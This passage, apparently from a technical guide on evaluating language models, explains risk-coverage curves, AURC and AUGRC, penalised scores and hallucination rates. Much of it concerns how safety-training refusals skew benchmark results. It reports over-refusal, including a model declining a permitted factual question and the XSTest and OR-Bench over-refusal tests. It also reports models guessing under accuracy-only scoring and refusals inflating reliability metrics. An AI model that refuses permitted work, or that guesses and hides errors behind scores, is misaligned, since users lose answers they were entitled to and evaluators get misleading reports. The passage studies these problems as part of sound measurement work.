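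The choice of confidence score can change the curve substantially even when the answers stay the same. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested five small models on multiple-choice questions. Qwen-7B got about 40% of the questions wrong on ARC-Challenge, a science test. Withholding the half of its answers with the lowest average log-probability reduced the error rate on the rest only to 36%. Withholding the half with the lowest self-verification scores reduced it to 12%.

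Researchers summarise this ranking ability with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random, and 1 is perfect. Self-verification raised Qwen-7B's AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.593 to 0.667 on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. It lowered TinyLlama's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.562 to 0.363, so that model was usually more confident in its wrong answers. Adding up the log-probabilities gave Qwen-7B an AUROC of 0.742 on TruthfulQA without a second prompt. However, adding instead of averaging can also change which option the software picks, so the two curves may describe different answers.

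Agreement did best in another comparison. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on three sets of factual questions, withholding the same number of answers with each method. On average, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong with mean log-probability, 75% with self-verification and 85% with semantic entropy, which measures agreement across ten extra attempts per question.

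The best source of confidence scores depends on the model and the task, so an evaluator should try several on the earlier model, using a separate set of questions, then apply the chosen one to both models. They shouldn't train the tested model to report its confidence. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to say whether it could solve a problem, using only the correct labels as training targets. The model then kept only 13% of its original performance on mathematics. Reinforcement learning avoided this damage, but even harmless extra training makes it harder to tell what the safety training did.

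A safer alternative is a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal state whether an answer is right and leaves the model's weights unchanged. When Zhang and colleagues trained models for accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B's own confidence signals often became much worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, while a probe refitted to the trained model declined less. Safety training could have a similar effect, so the evaluator should fit a separate probe to each model.

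If the model refuses, the evaluator should rescale the probabilities of the valid answers, as when estimating withheld answers, before using them as confidence scores. Otherwise, every refused question will look like one the model was unsure about.

### The area under the curve

Researchers often reduce the curve to a single number, the area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC. One way to calculate it is to average the selective risk over every possible stopping point:

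AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

Here R_k is the error rate among the k most confident answers. AURC is the error rate to expect if someone chooses the coverage at random. In the ten-question example, it is 0.153. Phalod instead starts the curve at a risk of 1 for zero coverage, which would give 0.188 for the same ten answers. The difference is negligible with thousands of questions.

A lower AURC is better, but AURC depends on both accuracy and the quality of the confidence ranking. With seven right answers out of ten, AURC would be 0.065 if all the right answers ranked first, and about 0.30 if the order were random. A model that got 90% right with random confidence scores would have an AURC of about 0.10, which is better than the 0.153 in the example. Zhang and colleagues found that training models for accuracy lowered AURC in 28 of 36 comparisons, including many where the confidence ranking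 got worse. A higher AURC after safety training could therefore mean lost ability, worse ranking, or both.

AURC also gives too much weight to confident mistakes. If the wrong answer in fourth place moves up three places to first, AURC more than doubles, from 0.153 to 0.337. If the wrong answer in eighth place moves up three places, AURC rises only to 0.204. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found that this can reverse a comparison. On CIFAR-10, one method had both higher accuracy and a better confidence ranking than another, but a worse AURC. The cause was a few highly confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. A few mistakes in the answer key of a question-answering benchmark could have the same effect.

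Some researchers subtract the lowest AURC possible at a model's accuracy, which gives the excess AURC. They meant this to leave only ranking quality, but Traub and colleagues note that the result still depends on accuracy. They propose replacing selective risk with *generalized risk*, which divides the number of wrong answers given by all N questions instead of only those answered. The area under this new curve is the AUGRC, and for right-or-wrong answers it has an exact formula:

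AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

Here a is the accuracy when the model answers everything, which is 0.7 in the example. In 16 of the 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has higher confidence, so AUROC is 0.762. The formula gives 0.050 + 0.045 = 0.095. The first term comes from the imperfect ranking, and the second would remain even if the ranking were perfect. Moving a wrong answer up the ranking past three right ones adds 0.03, wherever it starts.

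Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence methods on six image datasets. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of them. AUGRC is the better single score, but it still combines accuracy and ranking. Evaluators of safety training should report forced-answer accuracy and AUROC separately, and show the curves.

### How safety training changes the picture

When the evaluator can force both models to answer, each model has a full curve and a point on the same graph showing its coverage and risk when it can decline as usual. The table gives invented results for four simple changes. In all four, the later model answers 80% of the questions when it can decline.

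| | Risk at 60% coverage | Risk at 80% coverage | Risk at 100% coverage | Risk of the answers it normally gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model's curve | 7% | 12% | 20.4% | – |
| More caution | 7% | 12% | 20.4% | 12% |
| Capability loss | 11% | 17% | 26% | 17% |
| Worse confidence ranking | 14% | 16.5% | 20.4% | 16.5% |
| Refusals unrelated to uncertainty | 7% | 12% | 20.4% | 20.4% |

**More caution** moves the model left along the earlier model's curve. The earlier model answered almost everything, while the later one withholds its 200 least confident answers. The answers it still gives are the same, so an evaluator could have achieved the same result by setting a confidence threshold on the earlier model.

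**Capability loss** raises the curve. The best place to check is the right-hand end, where the model answers every question. Confidence scores have no effect there, and risk equals one minus forced-answer accuracy.

**Worse confidence ranking** flattens the curve but leaves its right-hand end unchanged. The model is as accurate as before when it answers every question, but withholding its least confident answers removes fewer errors. A poor confidence score can also flatten the curve, as average log-probability did for Qwen-7B, so the evaluator should check whether the change also appears with a second source of confidence scores.

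**Refusals unrelated to uncertainty** leave the curve unchanged but put the point for the model's usual behaviour above it. If the model refuses 200 questions at random, the other 800 have the same error rate as the full set, 20.4%. Withholding its 200 least confident answers instead would have lowered the error rate to 12%. If the model refuses unusually easy questions, the error rate can exceed 20.4%.

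Several of these changes can occur together. If the right-hand end rises and the curve also flattens, the model has lost ability and its confidence ranking has probably worsened too.

### Comparing a trained refuser at equal coverage

If we can't see the answers a model withholds, we can plot only a single point for it instead of a full curve. Comparing its risk with another model's is misleading if their coverage differs. Zhang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first has lower risk, but the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

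Retraining the refuser to reach a chosen coverage is difficult. Zhang and colleagues tested TruthRL, a training method that gives a model +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and an adjustable reward for abstaining. Coverage dropped abruptly when they raised the abstention reward from −1 to −0.9. Raising it further to 0 changed coverage relatively little, and not always in the expected direction.

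Their solution, Risk@Cov, adjusts the other model instead. The evaluator counts the answers the trained refuser gave, takes the same number of the earlier model's most confident answers and compares the two error rates. TruthRL with an abstention reward of 0 did better than the starting models' curve. Its average risk over nine combinations of model and dataset was 26.9%, compared with 31.3% for the starting models thresholded with semantic entropy to the same coverage. R-Tuning, which trains a model to say whether it is sure of its answer, did worse, with an average risk of 29.0% compared with 23.6% for the starting models at R-Tuning's coverage. Both methods train models to abstain when uncertain, so these results don't predict the effect of training on harmful requests, but the same comparison can be used to measure it.

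Zhang and colleagues also split the risk into parts. Let c be the trained model's coverage and r₀ the starting model's risk when it answers everything. Then:

risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

G_ans measures *answering ability*. It is the number of wrong answers training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions the trained model answers. G_dis measures *distinguishing ability*, the share of withheld questions that the starting model got wrong. Applying a threshold to the starting model gives a G_ans of zero because the answers don't change.

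On the trivia test TriviaQA, TruthRL gave Qwen2.5-7B a risk of 16.2% at 72.7% coverage, compared with 22.1% for the thresholded starting model. Better answers lowered the risk by 6.1 points, but TruthRL was slightly worse at choosing what to withhold, which added back 0.2 points. Across all nine combinations, its average G_dis was 84.3%, close to semantic entropy's 84.6%. The model trained to abstain had therefore improved mainly by answering better, which we could not have learned from the risk figures alone.

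Zhang and colleagues excluded questions where any of the compared methods produced an unusable response, because such a response has no meaningful confidence score. For safety training, the evaluator should repeat the comparison with incoherent responses counted as wrong, as with conditional accuracy.

When a model has been trained to refuse some questions, an evaluator can still draw part of its curve by ranking the answers it gives from most to least confident. For the later model in the 1,000-question example, this part would run from 0% to 80% coverage. It would show whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones among the 800 questions the model answered, but nothing about the 200 it refused.

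### The 1,000-question example at equal coverage

The later model's 800 answers include 144 errors, a risk of 18%. Suppose the earlier model's 800 most confident answers include 96 errors, or 12%. At equal coverage, the later model makes 48 more errors. If the two sets of answers were unrelated samples, the margin of error on this six-point gap would be about 3.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

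The gap could come entirely from refusals that remove too few errors. The earlier model makes 204 errors when it answers everything, and the threshold withholds 108 of them, leaving 96. If the later model would also make 204 errors but its refusals withhold only 60, 144 remain.

The gap could also come entirely from lost ability. Suppose the later model's refusals withhold 108 errors, as the threshold does, but the model would make 252 errors if forced to answer every question. That again leaves 144 errors among the answers it gives. The model's forced-answer accuracy would have fallen from 79.6% to 74.8%, whereas in the first case it would not have changed.

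The forced answers show that both explanations are partly right. The later model makes 226 errors when it has to answer everything, 22 more than the earlier model. Its refusals remove 82 of those errors, 26 fewer than the threshold removed. These two differences account for all 48 extra errors, so capability loss contributes 2.75 points of the gap and the placement of refusals contributes 3.25.

The formula from Zhang and colleagues divides the same gap differently. Suppose that neither model normally answers ten of the questions, and that the earlier model gets six of those ten right when forced to answer. Of the 200 questions that the later model doesn't answer, the earlier model then gets 126 right and 74 wrong. Of the 800 that the later model does answer, the earlier model gets 670 right and the later model gets 656 right.

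| | Extra errors from worse answers | Extra errors from placement of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answers from both models | 22 (2.75 points) | 26 (3.25 points) |
| Formula from Zhang and colleagues | 14 (1.75 points) | 34 (4.25 points) |

The difference is a net eight questions that the earlier model would get right and the later model would get wrong, among the 200 the later model refuses to answer. The formula misses that loss because it uses only the earlier model's answers to those questions. That also makes it practical when the later model refuses so firmly that no one can extract an answer. An evaluator who uses it should describe the first part as the loss on questions the later model still answers.

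If only a safeguard filter changed, the full curve can be drawn from the unfiltered model's results. Any gap between the filtered model's point and that curve comes from which questions the filter blocks, apart from chance differences between runs.

### Separate curves for each topic

The theory behind coverage–risk curves assumes that a model declines questions to avoid mistakes. A refusal based on a content rule has a different purpose, so it looks like a poor decision on the curve whenever it withholds a right answer, even if the policy required it.

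Content refusals also concentrate in a few subjects, so a curve for the whole benchmark compares the models on different mixtures of questions. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 questions are in chemistry and biology, and the later model answers 80 of those and 720 of the other 750.

| | Answered by the later model | Later model's risk | Earlier model's risk at the same coverage | Earlier model's risk when it answers everything |
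|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | 80 of 250 (32%) | 30.0% | 10.0% | 29.6% |
| Other subjects | 720 of 750 (96%) | 16.7% | 15.6% | 17.3% |
| All subjects | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 18.0% | 12.0% | 20.4% |

In the other subjects, the later model is about one point above the earlier model's curve. In chemistry and biology it is 20 points above, and its risk is close to the risk the earlier model has when it answers every question. Refusals unrelated to confidence would produce this pattern, though lost ability in these subjects could also contribute. The 30% figure also has a margin of error of about 10 points because it is based on 80 answers.

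Separate curves also help explain the overall gap. If the earlier model has to match the later model's coverage within each group, it makes 8 errors in chemistry and biology and 112 elsewhere. These 120 errors give it a risk of 15%, compared with 12% under a single threshold. Half of the six-point gap therefore arises because the single threshold kept more chemistry and biology answers and withheld more of the uncertain ones in other subjects.

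Research on thresholds has found similar problems with averages. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set a single confidence threshold meant to keep the error rate within a limit. When the mix of question groups shifted, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Setting separate thresholds by subject and difficulty prevented violations on ARC-Challenge for two of their three models but reduced coverage by 22 to 37 points. They did not set a threshold for any group with fewer than 30 examples. An evaluator who divides a benchmark into topics will face the same shortage of data, and should choose the topics before looking at the results.

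If a model refuses every question on a topic, its selective risk there is undefined, so it has no point to compare with the earlier model's curve.

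## Scores that treat a withheld answer differently from a wrong one

Coverage–risk curves keep errors and abstentions separate, but leaderboards usually rank models by a single number. Zhang and colleagues point out that any single score over all questions sets the value of an abstention relative to a right answer and a wrong one, even if nobody chose that value deliberately. Plain accuracy counts an abstention the same as a wrong answer, while the share of all questions answered wrongly counts it the same as a right answer. Accuracy minus that share counts it as halfway between a right answer and a wrong one.

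### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Plain accuracy gives no points for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so a model trained to maximise accuracy should never abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is one reason hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements, persist. They want benchmark designers to change how the tests that dominate leaderboards are scored, because adding more hallucination tests would leave the incentive to guess in place on all the others.

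They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and an abstention zero. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when p, the probability of being right, is greater than the threshold t. The formula is Chow's rule in different units. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, 75% means 3 points and 90% means 9 points. At a threshold of 25%, the penalty is a third of a point, so blind guessing on 100 four-option questions would on average gain 25 points from right answers and lose 25 points from the 75 wrong ones.

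### Scoring the 1,000-question example

Before safety training, the model in the example gave 784 right answers and 196 wrong ones, and withheld 20. After training, it gave 656 right answers and 144 wrong ones, and withheld 200. Whether this counts as an improvement depends on which of several published scores is used.

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.4% | 65.6% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 80.0% | 82.0% |
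| F-score | 0.792 | 0.729 |
| Correct minus incorrect | 58.8 | 51.2 |
| Hallucination rate | 90.7% | 41.9% |

The second and third scores come from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions with one correct answer each. Accuracy on attempted questions is the same as conditional accuracy. The F-score is the harmonic mean of conditional accuracy and plain accuracy. With C right answers, A attempts and N questions, it simplifies to 2C/(N + A), which gives 1,568/1,980 before training and 1,312/1,800 after.

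The F-score still rewards some guesses that are more likely wrong than right. Answering one more question raises the score on average whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. For the earlier model that threshold is about 40%, so guesses with a 40% to 50% chance of being right would raise its score.

The last two scores come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its main score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, so it runs from −100 to 100. This is the penalised score with a threshold of 50%. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, including those it answered partially or not at all.

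In 2022, Whitehead and colleagues proposed a similar score, *effective reliability*, for visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. An answer that is at least partly right scores its usual accuracy, which can be a fraction because human annotators sometimes disagree. A completely wrong answer loses c points, and an abstention scores zero. If every answer is either fully right or fully wrong, setting c to 1 again gives correct minus incorrect.

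In the example, the hallucination rate fell by more than half, even though the model's forced-answer accuracy also fell, from 79.6% to 77.4%. Most of the drop in the hallucination rate could have come from withholding answers at random. If the earlier model had randomly withheld 180 of its 980 answers, it would have kept about 640 right answers and 160 wrong ones, and its hallucination rate would have been 44%.

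This matters when a hallucination rate is part of a larger score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* bases 10% of the company's overall index on AA-Omniscience accuracy and another 5% on one minus the hallucination rate. With those weights, the earlier model in the example would score 8.3 of the 15 available points and the later model 9.5. The later model would move up the overall index, even though it is 7.6 points behind on correct minus incorrect, calculated from the same responses.

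### The break-even penalty

An evaluator can find the penalty at which two models tie. Let λ be the number of points a wrong answer costs. The earlier model scores 784 − 196λ and the later one 656 − 144λ, so they tie when:

λ = (784 − 656)/(196 − 144) = 128/52 ≈ 2.46

The later model scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 2.46 times the credit for a right one. The matching threshold is 2.46/3.46, or about 71%. The answer counts give the same figure more simply, because after safety training the model gave 180 fewer answers and got 128 fewer right, and 128/180 is about 71%. Losing those answers is worthwhile only for someone who wants answers to be more than 71% likely to be right.

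| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 78.4 | 65.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 58.8 | 51.2 |
| 71% | 2.46 | 30.2 | 30.2 |
| 75% | 3 | 19.6 | 22.4 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| 90% | 9 | −98.0 | −64.0 |

Above a threshold of 82%, which is the later model's conditional accuracy, that model's score is negative, and a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would beat both models by scoring zero. The later model is therefore the best of the three only at thresholds between about 71% and 82%.

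Even there, the later model's advantage is over an earlier model that answers nearly everything. If the earlier model gave only its 800 most confident answers, 704 would be right and 96 wrong. At a threshold of 75%, it would score 41.6, compared with 22.4 for the later model. Someone who needs reliable answers would do better to put a confidence threshold on the earlier model than to use the later one.

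The break-even point is also uncertain. Treating the 1,000 questions as a random sample gives a 95% interval for the threshold of about 59% to 83%, which corresponds to a penalty of about 1.4 to 5. The data therefore don't establish that the later model is better for users with a threshold of 75%.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the model will be used, since an error can do more harm in a hospital than in a trivia app. An evaluator should therefore report the score across a range of penalties, or at least publish the numbers of right, wrong and withheld answers so that readers can apply their own. An evaluator who has to choose one penalty should choose it before seeing the results.

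Kalai and colleagues recommend telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. This may change how many questions it answers, so each threshold needs its own run. If the model is not told the penalty, one set of responses can be rescored at every threshold.

### Three leaders on one benchmark

Before a round of new releases in November 2026, a different model led each of the three scores on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (correct minus incorrect), 54. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but wasn't among the top three on either of the other scores.

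Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%. Together with its net score, this implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 got 68% right and about 22% wrong, including questions that a fallback model answered. It would score higher than Carbon only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half the credit for a right one.

A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. On the benchmark's previous version, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can get a rate that low by declining almost every question it would get wrong, along with many it would get right.

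Comparing successive models shows why all the counts matter. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that accuracy rose from 65.4% for Fable 5 to 67.2% for Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose from about 22.0% to 23.8%. Right and wrong answers therefore both rose by about 1.8 points, so the two models tied on the net score. Fable 5 is the better choice if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

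GPT-6 Astra scores higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, however large the penalty for a wrong answer, because it got more questions right and fewer wrong. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra's accuracy was 4 points higher than Sol's and that its hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for Sol.

Scores from different months may not be comparable. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a net score of 40 in June 2026, but its September figures for the same model work out to about 43. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) had replaced the language model that grades the answers. That may explain the three-point difference, although it could have other causes.

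### The OpenAI–Anthropic evaluation

In mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models on two tests of factual knowledge, all without web access. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions.

In one test, models had to give facts about real people, such as a birth date or a short biography, and a response counted as a hallucination if it contained even one error. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 hallucinated very rarely. OpenAI's o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct responses but also hallucinated more. Whether the Claude models rank above o3 therefore depends on whether the score is hallucination rate or accuracy.

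On the other test, SimpleQA, OpenAI found that o3 and the two Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers, though o3 attempted nearly every question. When two models have the same ratio, the break-even penalty equals that ratio. For example, if both get half of their answers right, the break-even penalty is 1, even if one answers 950 of 1,000 questions and the other answers 300.

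| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answers 950 | Answers 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5 | 15.0 |
| 0.5 | 23.8 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | −95.0 | −30.0 |

The cautious model scores higher only when both scores are negative, so anyone who would prefer it should prefer a model that answers nothing. The Claude models' SimpleQA results are therefore less impressive than their low number of errors makes them look. They declined many questions, yet the answers they gave were no more reliable than o3's. They may have known less in the first place, or they may have withheld many correct answers. Distinguishing these explanations would require making the models answer the questions they declined.

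The music questions were especially hard. Sonnet 4 declined 81% of them and got 25% of the rest right, while Opus 4 declined 62% and got 50% right. OpenAI suggested the models did poorly partly because their developers had trained them to rely on a search tool. The test was almost trivial with search switched on.

### Training and testing at set thresholds

If the scoring rule causes the guessing, a better rule should help when developers train on it. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested this in October 2026. For a threshold τ, a right answer earned 1 − τ, a wrong answer lost τ and an abstention earned zero. Dividing these by 1 − τ gives the score that Kalai and colleagues proposed. The average score, which Terven and colleagues call utility, is:

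utility = coverage × (1 − selective risk − τ)

It is positive only if conditional accuracy exceeds the threshold.

Early experiments with three small and medium-sized models on two sets of trivia-style questions compared the threshold-based reward with one that gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The threshold-based reward led to higher utility in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 0.13 to 0.45. This supports the argument that rewarding accuracy alone encourages guessing. But utility was still below zero in five of the six, so the models would have done better there by never answering.

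The main study tested Qwen3-14B at thresholds of 65% and 85%, neither of which was used in training. Simply stating the threshold in the prompt worked badly. The model answered 79% of TriviaQA questions and got 43% of those answers wrong. Reinforcement learning made it far more cautious, but varying the training setup, including whether the reward depended on the stated threshold, gave no consistent gains across three training runs.

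Terven and colleagues identify one difficulty with their method, which compares several sampled responses to the same question and rewards those that score above the average of the others. If all the responses are answers, raising the threshold lowers every score by the same amount, so the differences between them don't change. The model can therefore learn what the threshold means only from questions where it sometimes answers and sometimes abstains.

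A separate selector worked better than the model's own self-verification scores, which were adjusted to behave like probabilities. The selector was an add-on trained to predict whether each answer was right, while the answering model stayed unchanged. The system gave only the answers whose predicted chance of being right exceeded the threshold.

| | Self-verification | Trained selector |
|---|---|---|
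| TriviaQA: coverage | 20.2% | 30.9% |
| TriviaQA: selective risk | 23.0% | 14.5% |
| TriviaQA: utility | +0.024 | +0.042 |
| NQ-Open: coverage | 10.7% | 9.5% |
| NQ-Open: selective risk | 63.6% | 43.0% |
| NQ-Open: utility | −0.031 | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector gave more answers and made fewer mistakes than self-verification. On NQ-Open, which the team had not used to train or adjust the selector, it again scored higher than self-verification but lower than abstaining on every question. An evaluator should include "always abstain" as a row in any table of penalised scores, because a model can outscore its rival and still score lower than a model that never answers.

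Grading errors also matter more when wrong answers are penalized. If the software marks a right answer wrong, the model loses one point under plain accuracy, but at a threshold of 90% it loses ten, because it misses the point it earned and takes a nine-point penalty. Terven and colleagues graded by exact text matching, then checked 150 responses by hand with help from ChatGPT. They found 40 correct answers that the software had marked wrong. They did not pick the 150 to be representative, so this doesn't give the software's overall error rate. Correcting the grades raised the selector's utility on NQ-Open from −0.012 to −0.004.

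### When refusals count as admissions of ignorance

All of these scores give zero for an abstention, whether the response is "I don't know" or a refusal on safety grounds. Training that only adds refusals will therefore replace some wrong answers with abstentions, which lowers the hallucination rate and, if the penalty for wrong answers is high enough, raises the score. The model can then appear better at recognizing questions it can't answer correctly, when it only refuses more questions on certain subjects.

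Content rules affect knowledge tests. On SimpleQA, Sonnet 4 declined to say where an Indian YouTuber had married because such details were "better left private". Opus 4 correctly named the palace. Sonnet 4 also declined to name the second video ever uploaded to YouTube, because it had no reliable information. OpenAI's grader uses the same label, "refused", for both of Sonnet 4's replies, though Sonnet 4 admitted ignorance only in the second.

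Safeguard filters can have a larger effect. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5's safeguards sent 9% of AA-Omniscience questions to Opus 4.8, whose answers counted towards the score. If those questions had gone unanswered instead, Fable 5's hallucination rate would have dropped from about 64% to 49% and its net score would have fallen by about 4 points, with no change in the underlying model. These estimates assume that Fable 5's own results on those questions would have matched its September average.

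### Scoring the two kinds of abstention separately

The remedy is to split the abstentions by reason, then calculate the reliability score only on questions that neither model refused. In the 1,000-question example, suppose 150 of the later model's 200 abstentions are refusals and 50 are due to uncertainty. The earlier model refused nothing, and it answered all 150 questions that the later model refused, getting 104 right.

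| | All 1,000: before | All 1,000: after | Without the 150 refused: before | Without the 150 refused: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 784 | 656 | 680 | 656 |
| Wrong | 196 | 144 | 150 | 144 |
| Withheld | 20 | 200 | 20 | 50 |
| Correct minus incorrect | 58.8 | 51.2 | 62.4 | 60.2 |
| Hallucination rate | 90.7% | 41.9% | 88.2% | 74.2% |

Leaving out the refused questions shrinks the drop in hallucination rate from 49 points to 14, so most of the apparent improvement came from refusals. The gap in the score for correct minus incorrect answers shrinks from 7.6 points to 2.2, because the later model is no longer marked down for right answers it refused to give. The break-even threshold rises from 71% to 80%, because the later model gives 30 fewer answers on the remaining 850 questions and gets 24 fewer right.

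The evaluator should report the refusals, 15% of the benchmark, beside this score, because the score excludes those questions. Forced answers, if available, show how much the uncertain answers differ from the refused ones. Suppose the later model would get right 16 of the 50 answers it withheld as uncertain (32%) and 102 of the 150 it refused to give (68%). Withholding the uncertain answers improves the score at any threshold above 32%, including the 50% that AA-Omniscience uses. Refusing the others improves it only above 68%, which is unsurprising because those refusals were never meant to prevent mistakes.

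When replies give no reason for abstaining, the evaluator should calculate this score twice, once excluding those questions as refusals and once including them as uncertainty abstentions. If the later model's hallucination rate is much lower in only one version, the evaluator can't conclude from these labels that safety training made the model more reliable.

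## Judging whether a refusal was appropriate

After separating refusals from admissions of ignorance, an evaluator still has to decide which refusals were warranted. Suppose people re-read the later model's 200 abstentions in the 1,000-question example and correct twelve labels. They relabel eleven refusals as uncertainty abstentions, all on questions the earlier model got wrong. They also relabel one uncertainty abstention as a refusal, on a question the earlier model got right. That leaves 140 refusals and 60 uncertainty abstentions. The earlier model answered all 140 refused questions and got 105 right.

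The answer key doesn't show which of the 140 refusals were warranted. Suppose the developer's policy forbids answering 40 of these questions and permits answering the other 100. The earlier model got 25 of the forbidden questions right, so refusing them reduces the number of correct answers by 25, even though the policy requires it. Refusing the 20 permitted questions that the earlier model got wrong doesn't lower the score, but those refusals are still over-refusals.

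### Writing the policy and labelling the questions

A usable policy is specific enough that two people applying it to the same question will usually agree. "Refuse dangerous biology" is too vague. A better rule states the subject, the level of detail and who may receive the answer. For example, a rule might let a model explain to anyone how a virus spreads, but give instructions for growing a listed pathogen only to verified researchers.

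Reviewers should label the questions without seeing any model's response, since a plausible reason for refusing could persuade them that a question was dangerous. They should also label the questions the model answered, or they will miss the ones it should have refused. It helps to settle the labels before the test. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sorted biology prompts into risk tiers by set rules and froze the prompts before running any model.

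Reviewers will still disagree. Suppose two of them label the 250 chemistry and biology questions in the example, and each marks 50 as forbidden and 200 as permitted. They agree on 222 questions, or 88.8%. That sounds high, but two people handing out labels at random in those proportions would agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (0.888 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.65

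A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A third reviewer rules 14 of the 28 disputed questions forbidden and 14 permitted, so the totals stay at 50 forbidden and 200 permitted. All three reviewers agree that the policy permits every question in the other subjects. The evaluator should keep a list of the disputed questions, because a conclusion that depends on them is weak.

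Designers of refusal tests mostly avoid this problem by leaving disputed cases out. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a set of biology prompts from the non-profit SecureBio, includes a prompt only if the project's experts reached a consensus on it. That makes the labels more trustworthy, but the scores then cover only cases where experts agree. Someone labelling an existing benchmark has to label the disputed questions too.

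The three language models that graded responses for Marshall and colleagues agreed about 96% of the time on whether a model had refused. That agreement doesn't show that they could judge whether it should have refused, which is a much harder question.

### Restricted questions in ordinary benchmarks

Many capability tests contain questions that a safety policy might cover. Marshall and colleagues count about 105 biology questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and hundreds on biology and medicine in Humanity's Last Exam, another hard test. WMDP-Bio consists entirely of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Researchers use it as a proxy for a model's ability to help with misuse, and as a target when they try to remove such knowledge. Developers may intend safety training to lower this score, so including it in an average of general knowledge would penalise them for achieving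 that aim.

How refusals are scored can also change which model leads. LatchBio tested models on BioSecBench-Function, a benchmark of 111 tasks about recovering biosecurity-relevant functions from real data. Opus 5 had the best endpoint pass rate, 50.3%, but when refusals counted as failures, Grok 4.6 led with 44.1%. Neither ranking shows whether Opus 5 should have done the tasks it refused.

With policy labels, the evaluator can report a third figure, accuracy on permitted questions only. In the example, the later model refused 40 of the 50 forbidden questions and answered the other ten. Suppose both models answered seven of those ten correctly. Over the 950 permitted questions, the earlier model would have 752 correct answers (79.2%) and the later one 649 (68.3%). The drop is 10.8 points instead of 12.8 because the later model no longer loses credit for refusals the policy required.

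### Look-alike prompts

Ability benchmarks usually contain too few harmful requests to show how well a model recognises them. Researchers therefore built separate tests with both harmful and harmless requests. XSTest was the first to measure over-refusal. Weidener and colleagues describe it as containing 250 safe but alarming-sounding prompts in ten categories. A question about how to kill a computer process, for example, uses the same verb as one about how to kill a person. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* database entry lists 450 items, including unsafe prompts that resemble the safe ones, and marks the test as saturated, meaning it now barely distinguishes between leading models.

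OR-Bench expanded the idea to about 80,000 prompts, with separate sets of harmless but sensitive requests and toxic ones. Across 32 models, those that rejected more of the toxic prompts also tended to reject more of the harmless ones. Some of the scores in circulation come from a simpler grading method. According to Stanford AIMS's *OR-Bench* entry, its version uses 150 prompts per set and detects refusals by string matching, which can miss indirect refusals.

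### Separating discrimination from strictness

The correlation in OR-Bench could arise simply because some models refuse more of everything. To tell strictness from discrimination, evaluators need two rates:

- The **hit rate** is the share of forbidden requests that the model refuses.
- The **false-alarm rate** is the share of permitted requests that the model refuses.

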